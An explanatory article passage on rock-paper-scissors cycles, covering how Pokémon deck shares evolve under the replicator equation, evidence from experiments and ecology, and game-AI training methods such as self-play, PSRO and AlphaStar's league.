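A matchup table shows which deck beats which, but not how many people will bring each deck next month. Players often expect a cycle in which Dragapult Dusknoir becomes popular, people switch to Gardevoir to beat it, then to Charizard Noctowl to beat Gardevoir, and eventually back to Dragapult. Depending on how people switch decks, the same three matchups can produce a steady cycle, a mix of decks that settles down, or swings that keep getting larger.

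### When players copy winners

The most common model of changing shares is the replicator equation. Biologists use it for organisms that reproduce faster when they do better:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of strategy i, fᵢ is its average payoff against the current population, and f̄ is the population's average payoff. A strategy's share grows in proportion to its advantage over the average. A strategy that nobody uses stays at zero, so the equation can't introduce a new deck.

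Players who copy successful decks follow nearly the same rule. Suppose each player at the next event copies the deck of a randomly chosen match winner. A deck's new share is then its old share times its win rate, divided by 50%. In a field of 60% Dragapult, 20% Gardevoir and 20% Charizard, Gardevoir wins 56.9% of its matches, so its share rises to 22.8%. Charizard wins 42.1% and falls to 16.8%. Dragapult wins 50.3% and grows to 60.4%. At that next event, Gardevoir is common enough to push Dragapult's win rate below 50%, so Dragapult's share falls at the event after it.

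In a zero-sum game, f̄ is always zero, so dividing the equation by xᵢ shows that the logarithm of a deck's share grows at a rate equal to the deck's edge against the current field. Over a full loop the shares return to where they started, so each logarithm has no net change and each deck's edge averages zero. Because a deck's edge is a weighted sum of the shares, its edge against the loop's average field is also zero. Only the equilibrium mixture gives all three decks an edge of zero, so the field averages 37.1% Charizard, 41.4% Gardevoir and 21.4% Dragapult over a full loop, even if no single event has that mix.

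The shares don't drift towards that mixture either. The sum of the logarithms of the decks' shares, each multiplied by the deck's equilibrium weight, changes at a rate equal to the mixture's average edge against the current field. That edge is always zero when the field contains only these three decks, so the sum stays constant. Because the sum is highest at the equilibrium, the shares stay on a closed loop around the equilibrium for ever. *The Rock-Paper-Scissors Game* (Zhou, 2016) gives the same result for three competing species.

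Real tournaments happen one at a time, so the shares change in steps. If a deck has an edge of e, written as a fraction, copying winners multiplies its share by 1 + 2e. The logarithm of 1 + 2e is less than 2e unless e is zero. The weighted total of the shares' logarithms therefore falls at every event, and the shares spiral outward.

We calculate that a loop near the equilibrium of the Pokémon cycle takes about 45 events and is about one and a half times as wide as the one before. If players copy only decks that won at least six of eight rounds, small edges matter more, so a loop takes about 11 events and is more than six times as wide as the last.

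New cards usually arrive well before 45 weekly events have passed, so slow copying can't explain large swings within a few weeks, like those of Magic's Badgermole Cub decks in early 2026. Players can change the field much faster by choosing decks that beat the last event's favourite than by copying that event's match winners.

Chance adds to the outward drift in small populations. Zhou simulated 1,000 individuals of three species, starting with equal shares. The shares followed a loop for a while, then swung more and more widely until only one species was left. The species with the weakest advantage over its prey is the most likely to survive, because its prey stays common and holds down the species that preys on it.

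### When the shares settle down

Rock-paper-scissors doesn't have to be zero-sum. Zhou gives the winner *a* points and the loser none, while a tie gives each player one point. Together, the two players earn *a* points from a decisive game and two from a tie.

| Winner's payoff | What happens to the shares under the replicator equation |
|---|---|
| a below 2 | They spiral outward, and each strategy in turn takes over almost the whole population for longer and longer |
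| a equal to 2 | They circle for ever |
| a above 2 | They spiral inward until each strategy has a third |

This is because the growth rates of the logarithms of the three shares add up to (a − 2)(1 − 3q), where q is the sum of the products of each pair of shares. The largest possible q is 1/3, when all three shares are equal. So if a is above 2, the product of the shares keeps rising until they are equal, and if a is below 2, it keeps falling. When the payoff for winning is high, a strategy does worse as it becomes common, because too many of its users' games are ties with each other.

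If rock-paper-scissors were scored like a Pokémon tournament, with three points for a win and one for a tie, play would therefore settle down. Choosing between real decks is closer to the zero-sum case, because most mirror matches have a winner.

Whether the shares cycle depends on how players switch decks, as well as on the matchup table. Suppose players move gradually towards the deck with the highest win rate against the current field, instead of copying winners. That deck has no edge against itself, so its edge over the field shrinks as more people play it. In a zero-sum game, the best available edge falls steadily towards zero, and the shares spiral in to the equilibrium. If everyone switches at once, the field jumps from all Dragapult to all Gardevoir to all Charizard and never settles.

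### Rock-paper-scissors in the laboratory

In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (2013), Cason, Friedman and Hopkins tested these ideas on groups of eight students. They used three versions of the game, all with the same equilibrium of 25% rock, 25% paper and 50% scissors. In one version, winning added more to a player's payoff, compared with a tie, than losing took away, so theory predicted that play would settle. In the other two, losing took away more than winning added, so theory predicted lasting cycles. They also reversed which choice beat which in one of these two versions, to check whether the cycles would reverse as well.

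Each player earned points against the group's average choice, and a coloured map on the screen showed what every choice would earn. In some three-minute periods, players could change their choice at any time. In others, all eight chose at the same time, once every nine seconds.

To count loops, the researchers drew a line from the equilibrium to the edge of the triangle of possible shares and recorded each time the group's average choice crossed it. Their index is the number of crossings in one direction minus the number in the other, divided by the total. For these two games, a value of 1 means every crossing went in the predicted direction, and 0 means there was no consistent direction. Wang, Zhu and Xu (2013), in *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"*, later found two errors in the counting program, and the table gives their corrected figures.

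| Index of rotation | Theory predicts settling | Theory predicts cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Any time, choices change gradually | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Any time, choices change instantly | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Every nine seconds, mixtures allowed | 0.38 (not significant) | 0.79 |
| Every nine seconds, one choice only | 0.13 (not significant) | 0.79 |

In the reversed version, which students played only with gradual changes, the index was −0.93. The cycles therefore changed direction when the payoffs did, as theory predicted.

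Surprisingly, play also kept cycling in the version that should have settled, when players could change at any time. The cycles were smaller there and usually shrank over the five periods of a block, but they didn't disappear. Cason and colleagues suggest that players overshot by adjusting too much at once.

Average play in this version was close to the equilibrium, at 23.6% rock, 26.5% paper and 50.0% scissors when choices changed gradually. In the versions with lasting cycles, the average moved away from the equilibrium towards the average of the predicted loop, which has less scissors and more paper than the equilibrium, or less scissors and more rock in the reversed version. The match between average play and the equilibrium in a zero-sum game therefore doesn't hold in every cyclic game.

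It is less clear whether people also cycle when they all choose at the same moment. Wang, Zhu and Xu found significant rotation in both of the table's doubtful cases after moving the end of the counting line from the equilibrium to a point near the students' actual average. But they searched the whole triangle for suitable points, which makes it more likely that the result arose by chance. With one choice at a time, the count was only 4.1 crossings in one direction and 3.3 in the other.

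A larger experiment gives better evidence. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, divided 360 students into 60 groups of six. In each of 300 rounds, the computer paired the students at random within their group, then showed them only their own result and their opponent's choice. A win earned 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100 points, depending on the group, and a tie earned one point. The researchers dropped one group whose members hardly ever changed their choice.

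Over the whole session, students chose rock 36% of the time, paper 33% and scissors 32%, close to the equilibrium of a third each. But the groups drifted from slightly too much rock to slightly too much paper, then too much scissors, and back to rock. They completed a loop every 32 to 55 rounds on average, depending on the payoff. The average rotation was significant at all five payoffs, including the three at which the replicator equation predicts that play will settle at the equilibrium, and it was no weaker in the second half of the session.

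The pattern was weak, though. In 11 of the 59 groups, the net rotation went the other way.

The students tended to repeat their choice after a win and, in all but the lowest-payoff groups, to switch after a loss to the choice that would have beaten their opponent. A model with only these habits, measured from the data, predicted rotation rates close to the real ones at every payoff, so the students didn't need to plan the rotation.

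Zhou reports that the model cycles even if players who switch pick their new move at random, provided that winners, losers and players who tied differ in how often they stay. When rock is slightly too common, paper players win more often and stay, while scissors players lose more often and leave, so the group moves towards paper.

### A share forecast for Pokémon decks

Ramos and Soria used the replicator equation to forecast which of their 14 Pokémon decks would gain players. Over a single step, a deck gains players if its expected win rate is above the field's average, here 48.0%, and loses them if it is below. Five decks were above the average: Grimmsnarl Froslass, Mega Absol Box, Gardevoir, Kangaskhan Bouffalant and Dragapult Charizard. The other nine, including Dragapult Dusknoir, were forecast to lose players.

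One day after the data ended, Ramos and Soria checked three of these predictions against the trends on Trainer Hill. Mega Absol and Gardevoir were rising, as predicted. But Grimmsnarl, which had the highest win rate of all, was falling. They explain that Mega Absol beats Grimmsnarl, so Mega Absol's rise pushed Grimmsnarl down, an effect that a one-step forecast can't capture.

This explanation is doubtful. Grimmsnarl's win rate was 4.7 points above average when Mega Absol had 7.2% of the modelled field. To bring Grimmsnarl down to the average on its own, Mega Absol would have had to reach about 31% of the field, which is very unlikely in a day. Players may instead have expected more Mega Absol and dropped Grimmsnarl early, or the trend may have been noise. The check is also a weak test of the equation, because coin flips would get at least two of the three predictions right half the time.

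Ramos and Soria add that the equation fits only if players copy recent winners, meet opponents more or less at random and can all see the results. Public decklists make this a reasonable approximation for Pokémon. A better test would follow the shares over many weeks and check whether each deck peaks after the deck it beats, as it should in a real cycle.

### Three kinds of lizard

In organisms, reproduction takes the place of copying, and the best-known case is the side-blotched lizard of western North America. Males have orange, blue or yellow throats, and each colour goes with its own way of finding mates:

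- Orange males are aggressive and hold large territories with many females, often at the expense of blue males.
- Blue males guard their mates closely, which keeps yellow males away.
- Yellow males hold no territory and sneak into other males' territories, which works best in the large ones of orange males.

Sinervo and Lively (1996), in *The rock–paper–scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies*, estimated each type's breeding success in the field and put the estimates into a model. The model predicted that the shares of the three types would oscillate, and they did over six years of observation. Each type could invade one of the others when it was rare and be invaded by another when it was common. Six years covers only about one cycle, so this study alone couldn't show that the cycle repeats, but later fieldwork has found cycles of about five years.

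In *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026) found only two variants of the gene behind the three colours. Researchers had assumed for three decades that there were three. All 44 orange males they tested had two copies of the orange variant, while 42 of the 45 blue males had at least one copy of the blue one. Most yellow males also carry the blue variant. Corl and colleagues think that a male with the blue variant turns blue if he wins a territory and yellow if he doesn't.

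Field surveys over 14 years support the idea that yellow has no gene variant of its own. The blue and yellow shares rose and fell together, while the orange share moved in the opposite direction. If yellow had its own variant, a rise in one colour would tend to lower both of the others.

This makes the system much more stable in simulations. In populations of 100 lizards, the three-variant model lost at least one variant within 1,000 generations in 91% of trials. The two-variant model, with 40% of the males that had a blue variant becoming yellow, lost one in only 3% of trials. Some forms of the two-variant model cycle about every six generations, close to the five years seen in the field, while the three-variant model takes 44 generations. Other forms settle into a steady mix, so the lizards are another case where the same kind of three-way advantage can lead to either result.

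UC Santa Cruz reported that a second lizard species plays nearly the same game, with white males in place of blue ones.

### Microbes that poison their rivals

Some strains of the gut bacterium E. coli make a toxin that kills sensitive strains. Other strains resist the toxin without making it, and they outgrow the toxin producers because making the toxin slows growth. Sensitive strains in turn outgrow resistant ones because resistance also slows growth. *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions among strains* (2020) credits an earlier study of three such strains with the first experimental demonstration of a cyclic ecology.

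Kerr, Riley and colleagues carried out that study in 2002. On a plate, where cells compete mainly with their neighbours, all three strains survived. In a mixed flask, the toxin wiped out the sensitive strain, and the resistant strain then displaced the toxin producer. The cycle of advantages was the same in both settings, so the cycle alone wasn't enough for all three strains to coexist.

Zhou's review explains why space matters. In simulations, each species forms moving patches, and the species compete only where the patches meet, so a species can disappear from one area without dying out everywhere. If individuals move faster than a critical speed, the chance that all three species survive drops from nearly 100% to nearly zero.

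A cycle can also appear along a single line of descent. Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020), in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, studied a yeast population that had evolved in the laboratory for 1,000 generations. They revived frozen cells from generations 0, 335 and 1,000 and grew them against each other in pairs. The cells from generation 335 were 3.8% fitter than the original ones, meaning they grew faster when the two competed. The cells from generation 1,000 were another 1.2% fitter than those from generation 335. The latest cells should therefore have been about 5% fitter than the original ones, but they often lost to them.

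The cause was a virus inside the yeast that makes a toxin and protects its host against it. By generation 335 the cells could no longer make the toxin but were still protected. By generation 1,000 they had lost the protection too, so the original cells could poison them. After the researchers removed the virus from the original cells, the generation-1,000 cells were 4.3% fitter than the originals at every starting mix.

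The virus lost these abilities because mutant copies outcompeted normal ones inside each cell, not because the loss helped the yeast. By generation 1,000, about half of 142 similar populations had also weakened or lost toxin production, and about a tenth had lost both the toxin and the protection against it.

These three yeasts would probably not cycle if they lived together. The original cells win only when they are numerous enough to make plenty of toxin. A few original cells among many of the latest ones would die out, so the last step of the cycle could never start. For the shares to cycle, each strategy has to spread while it is still rare.

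Poisons often favor whichever strain is already common. *Inhibitory interactions promote frequent bistability among competing bacteria* (2016) reports on 18 strains of Streptomyces, soil bacteria known for making antibiotics. The researchers grew each pair twice, with a different strain starting out rare each time. In many pairs, neither strain could invade the other, so whichever was common at the start stayed common.

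### How common are cycles in nature?

Ecologists became interested in cycles because they might explain why so many competing species live side by side. Under a strict ranking, the best competitor would eventually take over if nothing else held it back. A cycle prevents this because every species loses to another. But most surveys that test many pairs of competitors find something close to a ranking.

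Higgins and colleagues (2017) pitted 20 strains of bacteria from the same soil against each other in pairs. They found a strong hierarchy, which held up in several growing conditions, and no more cycles than chance could explain. Chang and colleagues (2023) ran hundreds of contests between bacteria taken from 12 stable laboratory communities. In most pairs, one strain eliminated the other, and the results formed a clear ranking, even though the strains had been living together.

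Later studies found similar results. *Transitive interactions among rhizobia determine their symbiotic fitness* (2026) tested bacteria that live in the roots of legumes. The strains formed a ranking when tested in pairs, and the ranking held in communities of six or eight strains. *Mechanisms of biodiversity between Campylobacter sequence types* (2022) found a strong hierarchy with a few loops among the strains infecting a flock of chickens. Some pairs of strains never occurred together, so the researchers filled in the missing results at random. They counted 125 cyclic trios on average, but filling in results at random probably overstates the number, as it does for decks.

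The evidence from plants is more mixed. Soliveres and colleagues (2015) found cyclic competition at more than 65% of the dryland and grassland sites they studied, and sites with more cyclic competition had more species. They estimated which plants beat which from how common each species was at each site, rather than measuring competition directly. Godoy and colleagues (2017) measured competition among 18 annual plants in the field. Depending on the method, 15–19% of the 816 possible trios were cycles, compared with the 25% expected if a coin flip decided each matchup.

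These results conflict less than they seem to. A site with ten species has 120 trios, so a few are likely to be cycles even if most are ranked. This may also help explain why sites with more species have more cyclic competition. Godoy and colleagues also tested whether cycles alone could keep species together. They removed from their model the differences in how species use resources, which make each species compete more with its own kind than with others. Without those differences, no cyclic trio could survive.

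Some reports of "non-transitive" competition describe advantages that don't add up, rather than cycles. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* (2025) checks whether the advantage of one microbial strain over another equals the difference between their advantages over a third. The two typically differed by up to about 20%. That is a large cyclic part, but strains, like decks, can still be rankable when the cyclic part is large.

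Natural cycles therefore exist but seem uncommon, and they are hard to find outside small groups of competitors. Corl and colleagues still describe examples as rare in species other than the side-blotched lizard. They suspect more will turn up in species whose males can switch strategies, because two of the three strategies can then share the same genes.

Most coexistence needs an explanation other than cyclic matchups. For example, bacteria can coexist by feeding on each other's waste. *Evolution and stability of complex microbial communities driven by trade-offs* (Huang, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reviews this and other trade-offs, including cases in a long-running E. coli experiment where a single strain evolved into several that live together.

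Competitors can also protect one another indirectly. If A harms B and B harms C, then A helps C. Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi (2026) show this with a mathematical model in *Emergent coexistence and the limits of reductionism in ecological communities*. They simulated 80 species with random effects on each other until the populations stopped changing. Many of the surviving communities contained pairs of species that could not live together on their own. In a community of ten species, up to 60% of the pairs could be of this kind.

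Three species usually need a cycle to survive together if no two of them can coexist as a pair. In larger groups, the many indirect effects between species can allow coexistence without a cycle. The model still produces coexistence when the species form a hierarchy, which matches the laboratory communities that Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi reviewed. In those communities, at most 0.3% of trios were cycles, compared with about 25% expected by chance.

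This has no equivalent in the zero-sum deck game. A deck that beats all the others always has a positive edge against the field, so under the replicator equation its share keeps growing until nobody plays anything else. Species can avoid this outcome because their numbers also depend on crowding within the species.

Indirect effects also make it hard to use pairwise interactions to predict which species will coexist. In one test, Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi assumed an error of about 10% in each measured interaction. In communities that were moderately sensitive to such errors, only about half of the groups of species predicted to coexist did so. In more sensitive communities, only 15% did.

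## Why does searching for the strongest strategy go in circles, and what helps?

People and programs looking for the best strategy can go in circles. The usual search takes the current champion, looks for something that beats it, and makes the winner the new champion. If the strategies can be ranked, every step moves up the ranking and the search ends at the top. In rock-paper-scissors, a search that starts with rock finds paper, then scissors, then rock again, and repeats this cycle forever even though each new champion beats the previous one.

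### Chasing the latest winner

Many game-playing programs learn by self-play, which is a search of this kind. The program plays against its latest version, adjusts until it wins, and then repeats the process against the new version. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that this assumes a program that beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. The assumption holds when a single rating per player decides every matchup. Self-play works well in such games because the opponent is always about as strong as the learner, and it has produced very strong chess and Go programs. In a cyclic game such as the disc game, an improvement against one opponent can make the program worse against another.

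The five Pokémon decks in the earlier table of edges show the same problem with real win rates. Suppose each step picks the deck with the largest edge over the current one. From Charizard Noctowl, the search moves in turn to Dragapult Dusknoir (an edge of 15.85 points), Gardevoir (14.2), Grimmsnarl Froslass (9.6) and Gholdengo Lunatone (0.45), then back to Gardevoir (2.6). It then cycles through Gardevoir, Grimmsnarl Froslass and Gholdengo Lunatone forever.

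A search can go in circles even when an unbeaten deck exists. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle in which each favourite wins 60% of the time, and a fourth deck, D, wins 52% against all three. D is unbeaten, but a search that starts with A never picks it, because the next deck in the cycle always beats the current one by more.

### Training against fixed opponents

We could instead choose a set of opponents and look for the strategy that does best against them. If rating differences decide every matchup, any opponent will do, because a change that helps against one helps equally against all. In a cyclic game, the result depends on which opponents we choose, so a search that tests only against rock will pick paper.

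In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) measured how specialized the winners of such a search can be. They used Core War, a game in which players write short programs that fight inside a simulated computer's memory, each trying to crash the other and be the last one running. The researchers ran a separate search against each of 294 human-written programs. In each search, a language model proposed changes to candidate programs, and the search kept those that did best against that one opponent.

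For 96.3% of the human programs, at least one evolved program could beat or tie them. But a single evolved program beat or tied only 27.9% of the human programs on average. The search could usually find a counter to a given opponent, but that counter was usually weak against the rest.

### Evolving Hearthstone decks

Fontaine, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping Hearthstone Deck Spaces through MAP-Elites with Sliding Boundaries*, searched for decks in two rounds. They used only Hearthstone's first two card sets, which still allow about 1.42 × 10³⁵ decks for each class (the type of hero a player chooses).

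Each search made new decks by replacing one or more cards in existing decks at random. A program played 200 games with each new deck, and the deck's score was the total difference between the two heroes' remaining health. The search grouped decks by the average and the spread of their card costs and kept the best deck in each group, so that it could keep both fast and slow decks. Each search tested 10,000 decks in two million games.

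The researchers searched for decks for three classes, each with an aggro and a control style of play. In the first round, the opponents were simple starter decks. In the second, they were the best decks from the first round.

De Mesentier Silva and colleagues later played the 12 resulting decks against one another. Their table shows whether the second round improved on the first.

| Win rate (%) | New deck against old deck | Old deck against all 12 | New deck against all 12 |
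|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter, aggro | 51 | 14 | 16 |
| Hunter, control | 64 | 50 | 56 |
| Paladin, aggro | 55 | 59 | 58 |
| Paladin, control | 57 | 67 | 67 |
| Warlock, aggro | 61 | 46 | 51 |
| Warlock, control | 45 | 57 | 56 |

Five of the six new decks beat the old deck of the same type, but only three had a clearly higher average against all 12 decks. The aggro Paladin deck shows how this can happen. The new version beats the old one 55% of the time, and the old one beats the new control Warlock deck 52% of the time. But that Warlock deck beats the new Paladin deck 52% of the time, so the three form a cycle. With 10,000 games per pairing, the margin of error is only about one percentage point.

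The second round was still useful because it produced the control Paladin deck that is unbeaten among the 12, although the old version of that deck has nearly the same average.

These results also depend on the program that played the games, which plans only to the end of its own turn. With a better player, the search might have found a different best deck. Every control deck the program played did better than the aggro deck of the same class and round. Neither aggro Hunter deck won more than 13% of its games against any of the other ten decks, although the researchers had chosen Hunter partly for its reputation for suiting both styles. Aggro Hunter decks also did worst during the searches, so overfitting to the starter decks can't fully explain their weakness.

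### Remembering past opponents

The simplest remedy is to keep old strategies as opponents. In fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951, each new strategy is the one that does best against the average of all the previous ones (the "best response").

We can run this by hand on rock-paper-scissors. Starting with rock, and switching whenever another choice is equally good, the first 15 choices are:

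- rock once
- paper twice
- scissors three times
- rock three times
- paper three times
- scissors three times

The choices still cycle, but their average approaches the equilibrium. After 15 choices, the history contains four rocks, five papers and six scissors. At every step, the best response, played once against each past choice, would win one more game than it lost. Counting draws as half a win, its win rate is therefore 55% against a history of ten choices and 50.5% against a history of 100.

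Kumar and colleagues tested the effect of memory in Core War. They began with 96 human-written programs and, in each of several rounds, evolved a new program to beat earlier winners. When each new program faced up to ten earlier winners instead of only the last one, the winners formed 77% fewer three-program cycles.

The new programs also became better against human-written programs that they had never faced. Programs from separate runs began to behave more alike, although their code stayed just as different. This convergence was weak and showed up only across many runs.

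Unlike fictitious play, this method had each new program fight all the remembered winners in a single battle. A program can do well in such a battle without beating every opponent one on one, which may be one reason some cycles remained.

Fictitious play also gives every past strategy the same weight, including the weak early ones. Later strategies then spend much of their training on opponents that no sensible player would choose.

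### Solving the table as it grows

A better mixture of opponents comes from the results between the strategies found so far. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, called their method policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. A policy is a complete way of playing the game, and an oracle is any procedure that finds a good response to a given mixture. The method works as follows:

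1. Start with one strategy, such as playing at random.
2. Play the strategies found so far against one another and record the results in a table.
3. Compute a mixture from the table, usually its equilibrium.
4. Train a new strategy against that mixture, drawing an opponent from it for each game.
5. Add the new strategy to the table and return to step 2. Stop when no new strategy gains anything against the mixture.

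The older methods are special cases that differ only in step 3. Putting all the weight on the newest strategy gives the search that repeatedly looks for a counter to the latest winner. Equal weights give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give a method called double oracle.

Rock-paper-scissors takes three rounds:

| Strategies found | Equilibrium mixture | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock | Paper |
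| Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third of each | None gains anything |

The first two rounds are the same as in the failed search. In the third, the failed search would return to rock, but PSRO still has all three strategies and can mix them. Rock has no weight in the second row but a third of the weight in the last, so deleting strategies that seem useless would be a mistake. Balduzzi and colleagues note that a strategy that looks dominated may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has found yet.

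The method also finds the unbeaten deck that the first search missed. Once A, B and C are in the table, their equilibrium is an equal mixture, and D is the best response because it wins 52% of the time. The new equilibrium is to play only D, and the search stops.

On the five Pokémon decks, starting from Charizard, PSRO produces these steps:

| Deck added | Equilibrium of the decks so far | Best response | Its edge |
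|---|---|---|---|
| Charizard | Charizard | Dragapult | 15.85 |
| Dragapult | Dragapult | Gardevoir | 14.2 |
| Gardevoir | 41.4% Gardevoir, 37.1% Charizard, 21.4% Dragapult | Grimmsnarl | 9.0 |
| Grimmsnarl | Grimmsnarl | Gholdengo | 0.45 |
| Gholdengo | 75.9% Gholdengo, 20.6% Grimmsnarl, 3.6% Gardevoir | None | 0 |

The three-deck mixture in the middle row looked safe when those were the only decks, but it would win only 41% against Grimmsnarl. The final mixture would also lose, to Mega Absol Box.

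### Exploitability instead of a top win rate

The last column of that table shows each mixture's exploitability, which is how much a best response gains against it. In a symmetric zero-sum game, this is the best response's edge. An equilibrium mixture has an exploitability of zero.

A strategy can have a high win rate and still be very exploitable. Grimmsnarl was the best choice against the actual Pokémon field, but its bad matchup against Mega Absol makes it exploitable by at least 13.9 points.

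Lanctot and colleagues compared PSRO and a faster, approximate version of it with a neural-network form of fictitious play on Leduc poker, a small game with six cards. The PSRO methods improved faster at first and did better against a fixed set of opponents, but fictitious play ended with lower exploitability. The researchers suggest this may be because PSRO mixes complete strategies before the game begins, while fictitious play learns more precise mixtures for situations deep in the game.

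Exploitability can also rise during a successful search. If PSRO starts from Gholdengo, the first best response is Gardevoir, which beats it by 2.6 points. The equilibrium between those two decks is Gardevoir alone, which Grimmsnarl beats by 9.6 points. Adding Grimmsnarl gives the final mixture. This search needs only three decks, compared with five when it starts from Charizard.

*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses population exploitability, which can't rise when the search adds a strategy. It is the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the strategies found so far can achieve when the opponent can play any strategy in the game. With Gholdengo alone, it is 2.6 points. Adding Gardevoir lowers it to 2.0, using a mixture of 75.9% Gholdengo and 24.1% Gardevoir, even though the equilibrium of those two decks is Gardevoir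 alone. Adding Grimmsnarl as well lowers it to zero.

### Rewarding new niches

Balduzzi and colleagues also judge a search by its whole population of strategies. To compare two populations, they let each side choose its best mixture and calculate the expected result. Adding strategies to a population can never make it do worse on this measure.

If a game contains both weak and strong versions of a cycle, a search that stops at the first equilibrium may never find the stronger strategies. In a weak version of rock-paper-scissors, the favourite in each matchup might win 60% of the time, while in the ordinary version it always wins. Playing an equal mixture is safe in either version. But against an opponent who always plays rock, strong paper wins every game, while weak paper wins only 60%.

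Their measure of diversity reflects this difference. For every pairing in the equilibrium mixture, they multiply the favourite's edge by the chance of drawing that pairing, then add the results. Rock-paper-scissors scores 16.7 points, the 60% cycle scores 3.3, and a population with one dominant strategy scores zero. Strategies that look different add nothing unless they also beat different opponents.

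To increase this diversity, the researchers changed step 4 of PSRO so that each strategy in the equilibrium trains only against opponents it already beats or ties with. Rock therefore trains against scissors and becomes a stronger version of rock. If it trained against paper, it would become more like scissors, and the population would lose variety.

They tested this method on Colonel Blotto, with ten coins and three fronts, and on a continuous version of the game. It beat the other methods in both games, while the final program from self-play did worst. But when the researchers kept every program self-play produced, that population slightly outperformed ordinary PSRO and fictitious play in Blotto. Much of self-play's weakness in that game came from discarding old strategies.

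If every strategy has a narrow weakness that no other strategy shares, the method can also fail by filling the population with specialists that are good for only one matchup.

### AlphaStar's league

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, used these ideas on a far larger scale. StarCraft II is a video game in which players build an economy and command an army in real time, usually without seeing everything their opponent is doing. Their program, AlphaStar, first learned to imitate human players and then trained in a league of three kinds of agent:

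- Main agents trained against one another and against past members of the league, meeting the opponents that beat them most often more frequently.
- Main exploiters played only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- League exploiters played against all past members, to find weaknesses shared by the whole league.

An exploiter doesn't have to be good against any other opponent. It is like a playtester whose only job is to beat the deck that the rest of the team plans to bring. The researchers periodically reset the exploiters to the imitation stage so they would keep finding different attacks. The league had three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters, and produced almost 900 saved versions in 44 days of training.

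In smaller experiments without exploiters, the researchers compared ways of choosing opponents. The last column shows the agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, harder ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
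| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest version, half harder past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Agents trained by self-play reached nearly the highest rating but typically no longer beat at least one of their past versions, which the rating alone would not have shown. Agents trained only against past versions kept their old skills but learned much more slowly. Combining the two methods did well on both measures.

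The researchers then added the exploiters:

| League | Elo rating of main agents | Relative performance of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters too | 1,824 | 62% |

The second measure, Balduzzi and colleagues' comparison of populations, is higher when a league is harder to exploit. On the usual chess scale, the 284-point rise in rating would mean winning about 84% of games against the original main agents. These experiments used only one map and one matchup between the game's three races, so the gain could be larger or smaller in the full game.

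The final AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. In the full league's equilibrium, older versions had little weight, which suggests that training was not going in circles. But AlphaStar played its human opponents anonymously, so the ranking doesn't show how it would do against people who could study its habits and prepare. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that giving exploiters specific goals made them much better at spotting weaknesses than AlphaStar's exploiters.

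### What these searches cost

The table of results grows with the square of the population. Fourteen strategies make 91 pairs, but 900 make about 400,000. Measuring all of those matchups to within five percentage points would take more than 150 million games. AlphaStar's way of choosing opponents needs less data because each agent uses only its own results against the others. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) aims to remove game simulation from PSRO altogether.

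For card games, finding new decks may take more games than filling in the table. A search like the Hearthstone one takes two million games per deck. Even at 10,000 games per pairing, the table would take fewer games than the searches until there were about 400 decks.

PSRO can also need many searches. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a rule chooses the mixture using only the current table, PSRO can, in the worst case, either fail to reach an equilibrium or have to add every strategy in the game first. In a game with 100 strategies, this can mean 99 additions even when the equilibrium uses only three. A rule with full knowledge of the game could reach that equilibrium in five steps or fewer, but no real search has such knowledge.

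Their own method gathers some of the missing information by training responses to several different mixtures. It estimates how exploitable the population would be after adding each response, then keeps the one with the lowest estimate. It also adds the best response it found while making that estimate. In their tests on several games, this came closer to equilibrium with fewer additions than earlier versions of PSRO, although each addition requires extra training. Another recent variant, *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026), aims to reduce how much play training needs.

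Training also finds only approximate best responses, so measured exploitability can be too low. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *JiangJun*, combined PSRO with tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves, to play Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. An opponent trained to exploit their program won only 8.41% of its games, while one trained to exploit a program that had learned by ordinary self-play won 25.53%.

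An exact best response would score at least 50%, since it could copy the program it faces. So unless more than 80% of the games were draws, the trained opponent was far from a best response. The comparison suggests that JiangJun is harder to exploit with this kind of training, but doesn't show how exploitable either program is.

Strategies that the search never finds remain a problem for every method. Vinyals and colleagues describe an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it starts building aircraft before it knows how to use them, it loses more often, so training pushes it back to ground units before it can learn. The researchers used human games to get past this obstacle. An agent trained without those games was rated only 149, below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" computer opponent.

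Deck building has the same difficulty, because a new archetype may need ten new cards before it works, and a deck with only three of them is worse than the original. Keeping many kinds of deck during the search helps. Kumar and colleagues' searches for Core War programs did significantly worse when they kept only the single best program at each stage instead of the best of each kind.

Language models may also help, because they can propose a complete strategy instead of changing an old one step by step. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses them to generate strategies as readable code. In Core War, programs that a language model wrote without evolution beat an average of only 1.7% of the human programs, so they still needed a long search to become competitive.

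## Do cycles disappear as play gets stronger?

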